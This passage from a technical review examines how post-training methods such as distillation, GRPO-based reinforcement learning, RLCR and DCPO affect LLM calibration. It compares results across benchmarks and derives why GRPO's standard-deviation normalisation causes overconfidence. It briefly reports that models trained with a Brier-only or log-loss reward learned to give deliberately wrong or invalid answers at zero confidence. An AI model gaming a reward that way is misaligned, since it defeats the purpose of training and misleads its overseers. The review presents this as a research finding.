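| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy changed by less than one point across the first four rows, so the differences in ECE come almost entirely from confidence. Estimated confidence on TriviaQA was 0.89 with only the supporting text, higher than the 0.85 without any reasoning. This is good evidence that stated confidence depends on the text before it, but not that training made the model a better judge of a given text, because the editing removed the considerations that would justify lower confidence.

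Chat models can get some of the same benefit without further training. When Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought into the prompt as examples, GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126. The improvement was smaller for Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.309 to 0.269) and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct (0.326 to 0.279). The comparison prompt contained no examples, so some of the gain may have come from including worked examples of any kind. Worked examples also improved calibration in Anthropic's base models.

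More reasoning does not always improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues extended chains of thought by adding "Wait," at the end, and calibration did not reliably improve. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on logic problems was substantially less calibrated after it solved them than before.

### Factual questions after distillation and reinforcement learning

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, separated fine-tuning on reasoning from the reinforcement learning that followed. At two sizes, they compared a Qwen2.5 chat model with R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 responses from an intermediate version of its reasoning model R1. They also tested a version of R1-Distill-Qwen at each size that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. These versions were DeepCoder-14B-Preview, trained on programming,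 and Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, the OR1-Preview of the previous comparison, trained on mathematics. Finally, they compared DeepSeek's chat model V3 with R1.

The models stated their confidence as a percentage. The table gives their ECE on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and FreshQA).

| Test | 14B: chat, fine-tuned on reasoning, after RL | 32B: chat, fine-tuned on reasoning, after RL | DeepSeek: V3, R1 |
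| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.760, 0.342, 0.222 | 0.752, 0.240, 0.183 | 0.570, 0.136 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.469, 0.244, 0.225 | 0.411, 0.217, 0.174 | 0.354, 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | 0.625, 0.719, 0.705 | 0.623, 0.702, 0.624 | 0.515, 0.324 |
| FreshQA | 0.436, 0.523, 0.514 | 0.438, 0.483, 0.442 | 0.356, 0.299 |

On mathematics and science, each stage has a lower ECE than the one before. On factual questions, the models fine-tuned on reasoning are worse calibrated than the chat models, and reinforcement learning partly reverses this. Zeng and colleagues call this pattern "U-shaped". Reinforcement learning removes nearly all of the added error at 32B, but only 10% to 15% of it at 14B.

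The first half of the U is not a controlled comparison, because DeepSeek built the R1-Distill models from Qwen2.5's base models, not its chat models. The R1-Distill models never had the chat training, so they only appear to have lost its effects, which may include a tendency to decline questions. R1 is not a continuation of V3's chat version either. DeepCoder and Skywork-OR1 do continue from the two R1-Distill models, so the second half is a real before-and-after comparison. However, their developers used different tasks, so the comparison can't show why the recovery differs between the model sizes.

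For an overconfident model, accuracy plus ECE approximates average stated confidence. DeepCoder's sum moved by no more than about one point during reinforcement learning on each of the four reasoning tests, including AIME, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Its stated confidence therefore hardly changed, and its ECE fell because its answers improved. Skywork-OR1's estimated confidence fell by 20 points on AIME and about 3 on each of two science tests, but rose by 4 on a set of logic puzzles. These changes have no consistent direction, as we would expect from a reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence.

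Zeng and colleagues found that DeepCoder had a higher ECE than R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on all four reasoning tests, by 0.005 to 0.028, when they asked for confidence in a second turn. This contradicts their claim that reinforcement learning gives the best calibration on reasoning tests whatever the prompt.

Tu and colleagues' figures on abstention and shared questions come from the same experiment, which used the models' stated confidence. The numbers in the two papers are identical, so they count as one measurement. Zeng and colleagues also report separately on the questions that only the reasoning models attempted. The four Qwen-based reasoning models got 2% to 4% of these right, with an estimated average confidence of 69% to 75%. An ECE computed only on shared questions excludes all of these errors.

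Abstention doesn't always disappear in reasoning models, though. In a comparison by Wei and colleagues (2024), cited by Zeng and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better calibrated on factual questions than its chat model GPT-4o and declined to answer more of them.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about factual questions, although both tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1. The format explains part of the disagreement, since Yoon and colleagues also found no ECE advantage for R1-Distill-Qwen on NonambigQA when it gave its confidence as a bare number. Difficulty probably explains another part, because these models answer about half of NonambigQA correctly but only 5% to 7% of SimpleQA, where even moderate confidence is far too high.

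Other studies find smaller or less consistent differences. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between chat and reasoning models on three sets of short questions, and suggested that such questions need little reasoning. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no relationship between stated confidence and accuracy in chat models answering science questions. Reasoning models did slightly better, mainly OpenAI's open gpt-oss models.

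*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger gap. The correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the chat models. The reasoning models also used more of the scale, with 61% of their confidence scores being multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the chat models. But the two groups were not matched pairs, so general ability could explain part of the gap. The models also lowered their confidence too little on hard questions, so overconfidence grew with difficulty.

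### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model's confidence before reasoning concerns whether it can solve the problem, while its confidence afterwards concerns whether one particular answer is right. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence before, during and after reasoning in models trained by three methods from the same starting point.

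They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same collection of mathematics problems. The first learned to imitate correct solutions written by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT). The second was trained using GRPO with a binary correctness reward (RL). The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own solutions and a stronger teacher model computes token probabilities for the same text. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token. The student learns from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, but gets a signal at each token instead of one reward for the whole answer.

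Li and colleagues did not ask the models for their confidence. They calculated it from the probabilities of the $k$ most likely next tokens:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

The score is higher when one token dominates, because the others have very low probabilities. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20. The score isn't a probability of being right, so ECE can't be computed from it. The study measures only ranking, although it uses the word "calibration".

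The confidence before reasoning is the score at the first token of the response. Its AUROC in the table measures how well it separates problems that the model solves by majority vote from those it doesn't. For the confidence after reasoning, Li and colleagues averaged the score over each complete solution, kept the 10% of solutions with the highest averages, and took the majority vote among those. All values are averaged over four mathematics tests.

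| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| After SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| After RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| After on-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The RL model was the worst before reasoning and the only one to benefit clearly from the filter afterwards. Li and colleagues attribute the poor start to the reward, which depends on the final result and gives no direct signal about how certain the model should be at the first token. Once the model has settled on an approach, the probabilities in right and wrong solutions diverge. This could be because training reinforces steps that tend to lead to right answers, so wrong solutions more often contain steps to which the model assigns lower probability.

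The explanation accounts for an uninformative first token, which would give an AUROC of about 0.5, but not for an AUROC of 0.320. That value means the model was usually *more* confident at the start of problems it failed than at the start of problems it solved. Reversing the ranking would give 0.680, higher than any other model in the table. The first token of a solution is often a stock phrase, and perhaps the RL model opens hard problems more uniformly, but the study doesn't test this.

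After on-policy distillation, confidence was useful early in the chain of thought, but later the model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones, so keeping the most confident solutions lowered accuracy. After SFT, the confidence gap between right and wrong solutions stayed fairly steady as the model wrote, so weak solutions could be abandoned early. On AIME 2024, doing so raised the SFT model's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% with 30% of the tokens.

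The RL model's 5.4-point gain from the filter is less certain than it looks, because about 84% of it comes from the two small AIME tests. On the larger MATH-500, the gain was 3.5 points. All the models also came from one chat model that Alibaba had already post-trained, so the experiment doesn't show what RLVR does to a base model's confidence.

### How better stated confidence fits with a calibration loss

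The comparisons of released models start from chat models that are already overconfident. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the two confidence ranges between 0.8 and 1 for more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers. A reasoning model could therefore be better calibrated than the chat model but much worse than the base model. For example, the base model might have an ECE of 0.05, the chat model built from it 0.30, and the reasoning model 0.20. Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues tested base models, so they can't rule this out.

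Their results also concern stated confidence, while the theory of sharpening concerns the probabilities of answers. The calibration of stated confidence can improve while that of another confidence measure gets worse. For example, reasoning made agreement confidence too low in the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested.

Reasoning also gives a model new evidence while it answers. Suppose its first answer is right 60% of the time and it then checks the result by another method. If the check confirms 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a confirmed answer is right 82% of the time and an unconfirmed one 18%. A model that states about 80% for confirmed answers and 20% for unconfirmed ones is well calibrated and can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A chat model that skips the check can at best state 60% every time. Training with binary rewards may teach a model to make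 such checks because they raise accuracy, which would indirectly improve its stated confidence.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, was overconfident on factual questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.178 on the kind of question used in the study's training and 0.542 on other kinds. A simple linear classifier produced well-calibrated confidence estimates from the model's internal activations, so the model's stated confidence left out information that was present in those activations.

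### Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

For the strongest proprietary models, the longest public record of stated confidence comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists accuracy and a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

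Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ECE. When the test came out, every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 points. On 24 November 2026, the highest-scoring entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39 points, and the second-highest had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20 points.

The table's figures for two older OpenAI models come from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The rest come from an encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduced Scale's figures in May 2026.

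| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 54 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97 |

The sum of accuracy and calibration error is an upper limit on average confidence, give or take a few points. This sum is as high for Muse Spark as for o1, although Muse Spark's calibration error is 33 points lower. Much of the improvement in calibration error since o1 may therefore come from higher accuracy, not from lower confidence.

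o3, the exception in the table, shows why a low error can mislead. Its average confidence was 55%, against 93% for o1, but Han and colleagues found almost no relationship between its confidence and accuracy. When they replaced its confidence scores with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error was 36, barely above the 34 for the real scores. At an accuracy of 54.8%, random numbers would give an error of about 29 or slightly less, so the leading entry's 39 is worse than random and the second entry's 20 is better.

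Han and colleagues also tested o3 on GSM8K, where it answered 97% of the questions correctly but stated an average confidence of only 84%, with a calibration error of 24. Prompting o3 to explain its confidence score lowered the error to 9 without any training, even though o3 still gave no explanation.

The choice of questions also affects the results, because reviewers only considered questions that several leading models of the time had answered incorrectly. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in the answer key could be incorrect, and according to an earlier version of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's team partially replicated the finding. A model that gives the right answer with high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

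Readers can use these figures to rank models on one test, but not to identify what in training caused the differences. Between o1 and GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI could have changed the pre-training data, the model size, every stage of post-training and the amount of reasoning per question.

### Other tests of frontier models

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. More reasoning effort generally improved the scores, but newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models scored better than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly.

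Calibration can also differ widely between developers' models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the "clean" version of the test and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

Calibration errors are much larger on problems at the edge of a model's ability. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved three of the eight conjectures it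 rated at 80% to 89%, but only two of the 42 it rated at 50% to 59%.

### What developers publish

Developers have the checkpoints from each training stage, so they could answer some of the open questions about training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine reports, including those for DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, which all have reasoning modes. Another of the nine is the report for Olmo 3, whose developers released the checkpoints needed to measure calibration at each stage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it does not show whether newer reports include calibration results.

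Outside organizations publish some of the missing calibration results. The Center for AI Safety, which created Humanity's Last Exam with Scale, includes miscalibration on that test among the six risk measures on its public dashboard, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. But their coverage is uneven. Scale's leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but doesn't list its calibration error.

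## Experiments that change the reward or the algorithm

Released models differ in too many ways for anyone to trace a calibration loss to a single cause. A more direct test is to keep the model and data fixed and change one part of training. These experiments have changed the algorithm, the reward, or which tokens receive the reward.

### Forecasts of random outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast yes-or-no events whose outcomes are partly random. The model states a probability $\hat p$ that the event will happen. Its reward is $\ln \hat p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-\hat p)$ if it doesn't. This is log loss with the sign reversed, so the expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability. If an algorithm still produces overconfident forecasts with this reward, something other than the reward is causing the overconfidence.

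The experiment compared GRPO with PPO, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward, and it doesn't divide the difference by the standard deviation either.

The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own rate of "yes" outcomes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, it used a table of adjustable probabilities for 99 possible forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B read the name of a gene and predicted whether reducing that gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. The outcomes came from a large laboratory screen, and the test used genes absent from training.

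In the table, ECE compares the forecasts with how often the events happened, and accuracy counts any forecast above 0.5 as a "yes".

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
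| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO learned to forecast 0.01 for every category with a rate below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above it. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this strategy has an ECE of 0.24, which matches the measured value. Accuracy was 75% for all four algorithms, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls.

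For the gene data, Bereket and Leskovec tested all four models at the same training step. That step was the best one for the three well-calibrated models, but GRPO's reward on validation questions had begun to fall much earlier. The value of 0.292 therefore reflects extended GRPO training, and an earlier checkpoint might have been less overconfident.

### How the division creates overconfidence

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half the responses in a group forecast 0.7 while the other half forecast 0.9. GRPO scores all of them against the same outcome. Training then makes each response more or less likely depending on its advantage, which is its reward relative to the group's average.

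| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, no division | Advantage of 0.9, with division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event happens (70%) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen (30%) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the forecast of 0.9 has a small positive advantage when the event happens and a much larger negative one when it doesn't. Its average advantage is negative, so training correctly makes it less common. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.13 when the event happens and 0.55 when it doesn't, and dividing by it gives both advantages a magnitude of 1. The large penalty then counts no more than the small gain, and because the event happens more often than not, training reinforces the overconfident forecast.

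The bias also feeds on itself. Suppose the forecasts cluster closely around some value $m$. The spread of the rewards is then proportional to $1/m$ if the event happens and to $1/(1-m)$ if it doesn't. Dividing by these spreads has the same effect as training on an event with a different probability $\tilde p$, where

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

If the true probability and the current forecasts are both 0.7, the training target is 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to 0.93. For events that are more likely than not, the target is always above the current forecast, so forecasts rise to the top of the scale, and they fall to the bottom for events that are less likely than not. The artificial experiment shows this pattern.

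A reward based on the Brier score gives the same formula, because the spreads are then proportional to $1-m$ and $m$, which have the same ratio. Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias in simulated advantages with a Brier reward, but they trained models only with the log reward.

They also prove that without the division, the expected advantage is $(G-1)/G$ times its true value, where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Removing the division works because the expected update still points in the right direction, although with groups of four it is only three-quarters of its proper size. GRPO, like PPO, also limits how far one batch can move the model. In the artificial experiment, even a very tight limit left GRPO just as overconfident and the other methods well calibrated.

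### Events with more than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended this analysis to events with several possible outcomes. They trained a language model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search news articles and forecast events such as those on a prediction market. They prove that, in large groups, the division replaces the correct probability $q_k$ of outcome $k$ with one proportional to

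$$\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rewards that the forecasts would receive if outcome $k$ occurred, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

With more than two outcomes, training does not always produce overconfidence. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the spreads are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, training pushes the model toward 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, which is too sharp. If the spreads are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, training pushes it toward one-third each, which is too flat. Other spreads can move probability from one outcome to another.

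Ye and colleagues also report that the division made the model's probability forecasts worse but hardly changed how often the outcome it rated most likely was correct, as in the gene experiment. Their proof covers a single update with the evidence held fixed, so it doesn't show how well calibrated a forecasting agent will be after training.

A related method, *UCPO*, is for training that rewards expressing uncertainty. It normalizes certain and uncertain responses separately to remove a bias in the advantages.

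### Does the bias affect mathematics?

Most RLVR runs use problems with fixed answers and a binary correctness reward. In these runs, GRPO's division by the standard deviation mostly changes how much each problem counts, giving more weight to very easy and very hard problems. GRPO divides every advantage for a problem by the same number, so right answers still have positive advantages and wrong answers negative ones. If 4 of 8 responses to a problem are right, that number is 0.50, and if 1 of 8 is right, it is 0.33.

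A fixed answer can look random to a model that is uncertain. For example, the model may be unable to tell apart questions for which answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. Even then, dividing by the standard deviation favours neither answer. If 6 of 8 responses are A, the standard deviation is 0.43 whichever answer is right. The model still becomes overconfident in A because A has the higher expected reward, so removing the division wouldn't prevent the overconfidence.

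The bias that Bereket and Leskovec found matters when the reward also scores the confidence that a model states, though it does not explain why binary rewards sharpen answer probabilities. Suppose eight responses to a problem give the same final answer with different confidence scores. They are all right or all wrong, and if the model can't tell which, choosing a confidence score is the same task as forecasting a random event. Developers who add a proper scoring rule to GRPO but keep its division by the standard deviation of rewards could therefore train the model to be overconfident in the scores they want to calibrate.

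### A reward for honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward to account for the model's stated confidence. Under its method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. RLCR scores a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, then subtracts the squared difference between $q$ and that score. The reward is therefore $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one.

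If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, and that reward is then $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 0.7, and 0.40 if it states 1.0. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average.

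The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer that has probability $p$ of being correct gets an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$ if the model reports its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, which is higher than the expected reward for any uncertain answer. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only this penalty, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect.

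The scoring rule also matters. If log loss replaces the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest one whose chance of being right is below about 65%. In a small test, models guessed the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model trained with log loss learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the model trained with the Brier penalty kept guessing, with an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. On a realistic question-answering task, the log-loss model didn't collapse and was only slightly worse than the Brier model.

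### Plain RLVR and RLCR compared

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and used no KL penalty. They also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which avoids the bias in forecasts of random outcomes.

The researchers trained one set of models on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so many had no certain answer. They trained another set on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives results on the kind of question used in training, along with average results over five or six other tests.

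| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
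| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR had a much lower ECE than RLVR in all four comparisons, with similar accuracy. After HotpotQA training, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.69 with RLCR and 0.50 with RLVR, so only the RLCR model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which lowering every score equally would not have achieved. The RLCR model's scores covered the whole scale, while nearly all the RLVR model's scores were between 0.9 and 1. On other tests, the RLCR model was still overconfident, and the confidence it gave to contradictory answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

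After RLVR, the model still had usable evidence about its errors, but the training gave it no incentive to report that evidence. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than that of RLCR's stated confidence, although the ECE was 0.36. A second model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right had an ECE of only 0.07.

### The reward or the prompt?

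RLCR changes the reward used in RLVR and also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues tested each HotpotQA-trained model with and without the analysis.

| Reward in training | Analysis before confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
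| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Changing the reward lowered the ECE by 0.28 to 0.31 on HotpotQA, while adding the analysis lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.06. This is good evidence that the reward determines how a model states its confidence. The analysis lowered the RLVR model's ECE more on other tests, by 0.07.

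The second row also weakens the paper's claim that "ordinary RL hurts calibration". RLVR raised the ECE only on the other tests. With the analysis prompt, the RLVR model's ECE on those tests was 0.39, no worse than the base model's. Its average stated confidence there, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, was 0.92, compared with 0.93 for the base model.

In the main comparison, the researchers also asked the two models for their confidence in different ways. The base model gave its confidence as part of its response, whereas the researchers added a sentence to the RLVR model's finished response asking for a number from 0 to 100. This difference may explain some of the apparent harm. The base model might also have improved with the analysis prompt, but Damani and colleagues did not test that, so the effect of RLVR on stated confidence in these runs remains uncertain.

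RLCR's Brier penalty also improved the calibration of stated confidence in two other models, while RLVR's binary reward barely changed it. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the ECE on other tests was 0.48 both before and after RLVR, and 0.20 after RLCR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.28 before RLVR, 0.29 after it and 0.17 after RLCR.

### The gradient-conflict argument

Ma and colleagues argue that rewards such as RLCR's force a choice between accuracy and calibration. In their Proposition 4.2, they consider all the responses a model might give to one question, and assume that average confidence is higher than accuracy and that right responses tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. They conclude that the change in the model's weights that most increases accuracy works against the change that most reduces calibration error.

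The reasoning is that raising accuracy moves probability from wrong responses to right ones. Right responses have higher confidence, so average confidence rises even though it was already too high. For example, suppose confidence is 0.95 for right responses and 0.85 for wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, average confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.91.

But the gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk in this example, from 0.40 to 0.31. The proof doesn't account for this because it holds accuracy fixed when calculating how the calibration error changes, although Ma and colleagues define that error in terms of both confidence and accuracy. If the error is the squared gap between average confidence and average accuracy, the full calculation gives a conflict only when confidence is more than 1.0 higher for right responses than for wrong ones, which is impossible because confidence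 can't exceed 1. The proposition holds only for a method that treats accuracy as a fixed target while changing which responses the model gives.

In RLCR, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one at any stated confidence $q$, so the reward never favours a wrong answer over a right one at the same confidence. But the difference shrinks from 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 to 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1, so a model that accurately reports low confidence on hard problems gets little reward for solving them. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward in plain RLVR, but only 0.03 in RLCR if the stated confidence matches the chance of success. This could slow learning on hard problems even though the goals of accuracy and calibration don't conflict.

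### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), gives different rewards to different tokens. The reasoning and the answer receive the usual binary correctness reward. The confidence score that follows receives a penalty equal to its distance from a target, and this penalty affects only the confidence tokens. The target is halfway between the group's accuracy and the response's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 6 of the 8 responses in a group are right, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one.

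The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over five mathematics tests. All but the first row use stated confidence.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, token probability | 60.4% | 0.263 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.137 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy with a much lower ECE. Removing the separation between rewards lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE, which is the most direct evidence that separate rewards help. On three programming tests, GRPO had an average accuracy of 51.4% and an ECE of 0.287, compared with 48.2% and 0.186 for RLCR and 51.5% and 0.175 for DCPO.

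The theory behind DCPO is weaker than these results. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest confidence if the penalty is a proper scoring rule, but the distance they use as the penalty isn't one. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a question and can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones. The target is 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. Because right responses are more common, the model minimizes the average distance by always stating 0.85, which is 15 points too high. A target based only on the group's accuracy would remove this incentive. That version had a lower ECE than DCPO on MATH-500 (0.038 against 0.049) but a much higher one on the two AIME competition tests, so its average ECE was 0.209.

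### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

The two groups disagree about how RLCR affects accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) claims "no loss in accuracy" in its conference abstract, but only "maintaining strong accuracy" in a revised version. In the paper's results, RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate than RLVR on HotpotQA and 0.2 points less accurate on mathematics. On the other tests, it was 2.3 points more accurate after HotpotQA training and 1.6 points less accurate after mathematics training. Ma and colleagues found RLCR 3.9 points less accurate than ordinary GRPO.

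Most of that 3.9-point loss may come from asking for a confidence score. GRPO's accuracy was 3.0 points lower when the model had to state its confidence, which leaves a difference of 0.9 points between GRPO and RLCR. However, the DCPO model also states its confidence, and it was 4.3 points more accurate than the RLCR model. About 60% of that gap comes from the two small AIME tests, and both methods scored 90.2% on MATH-500.

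When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 36.3% with GRPO, 36.5% with DCPO and 28.8% with RLCR. On 500 problems, RLCR's 7.5-point loss relative to GRPO is unlikely to be chance. The loss also fits RLCR's weak incentive on hard problems, because Llama failed most of the problems, while Qwen3-8B solved nine in ten and lost no accuracy.

Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Damani and colleagues started from a base model, sampled 32 responses to each question and removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Ma and colleagues started from post-trained models and sampled 8 responses. If they kept the division when they reran RLCR, it would have biased stated confidence towards 0 and 1. They did find that RLCR's confidence scores collapsed towards extreme values, whereas the scores in the original experiments covered the whole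 range.

The groups also differ on whether separate rewards help. Damani and colleagues took a model that had finished RLVR and used the Brier penalty to train only its analysis and confidence tokens. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and the ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a finished RLVR model may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers reinforce each other. DCPO trains both skills from the start, so its better results fit either explanation.

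The results suggest that a model can be well calibrated without losing accuracy, but that RLCR can reduce accuracy on problems the model rarely solves. Rerunning RLCR and DCPO with the same division rule, group size and starting model would provide stronger evidence than the gradient argument does.

### Repairs and causes

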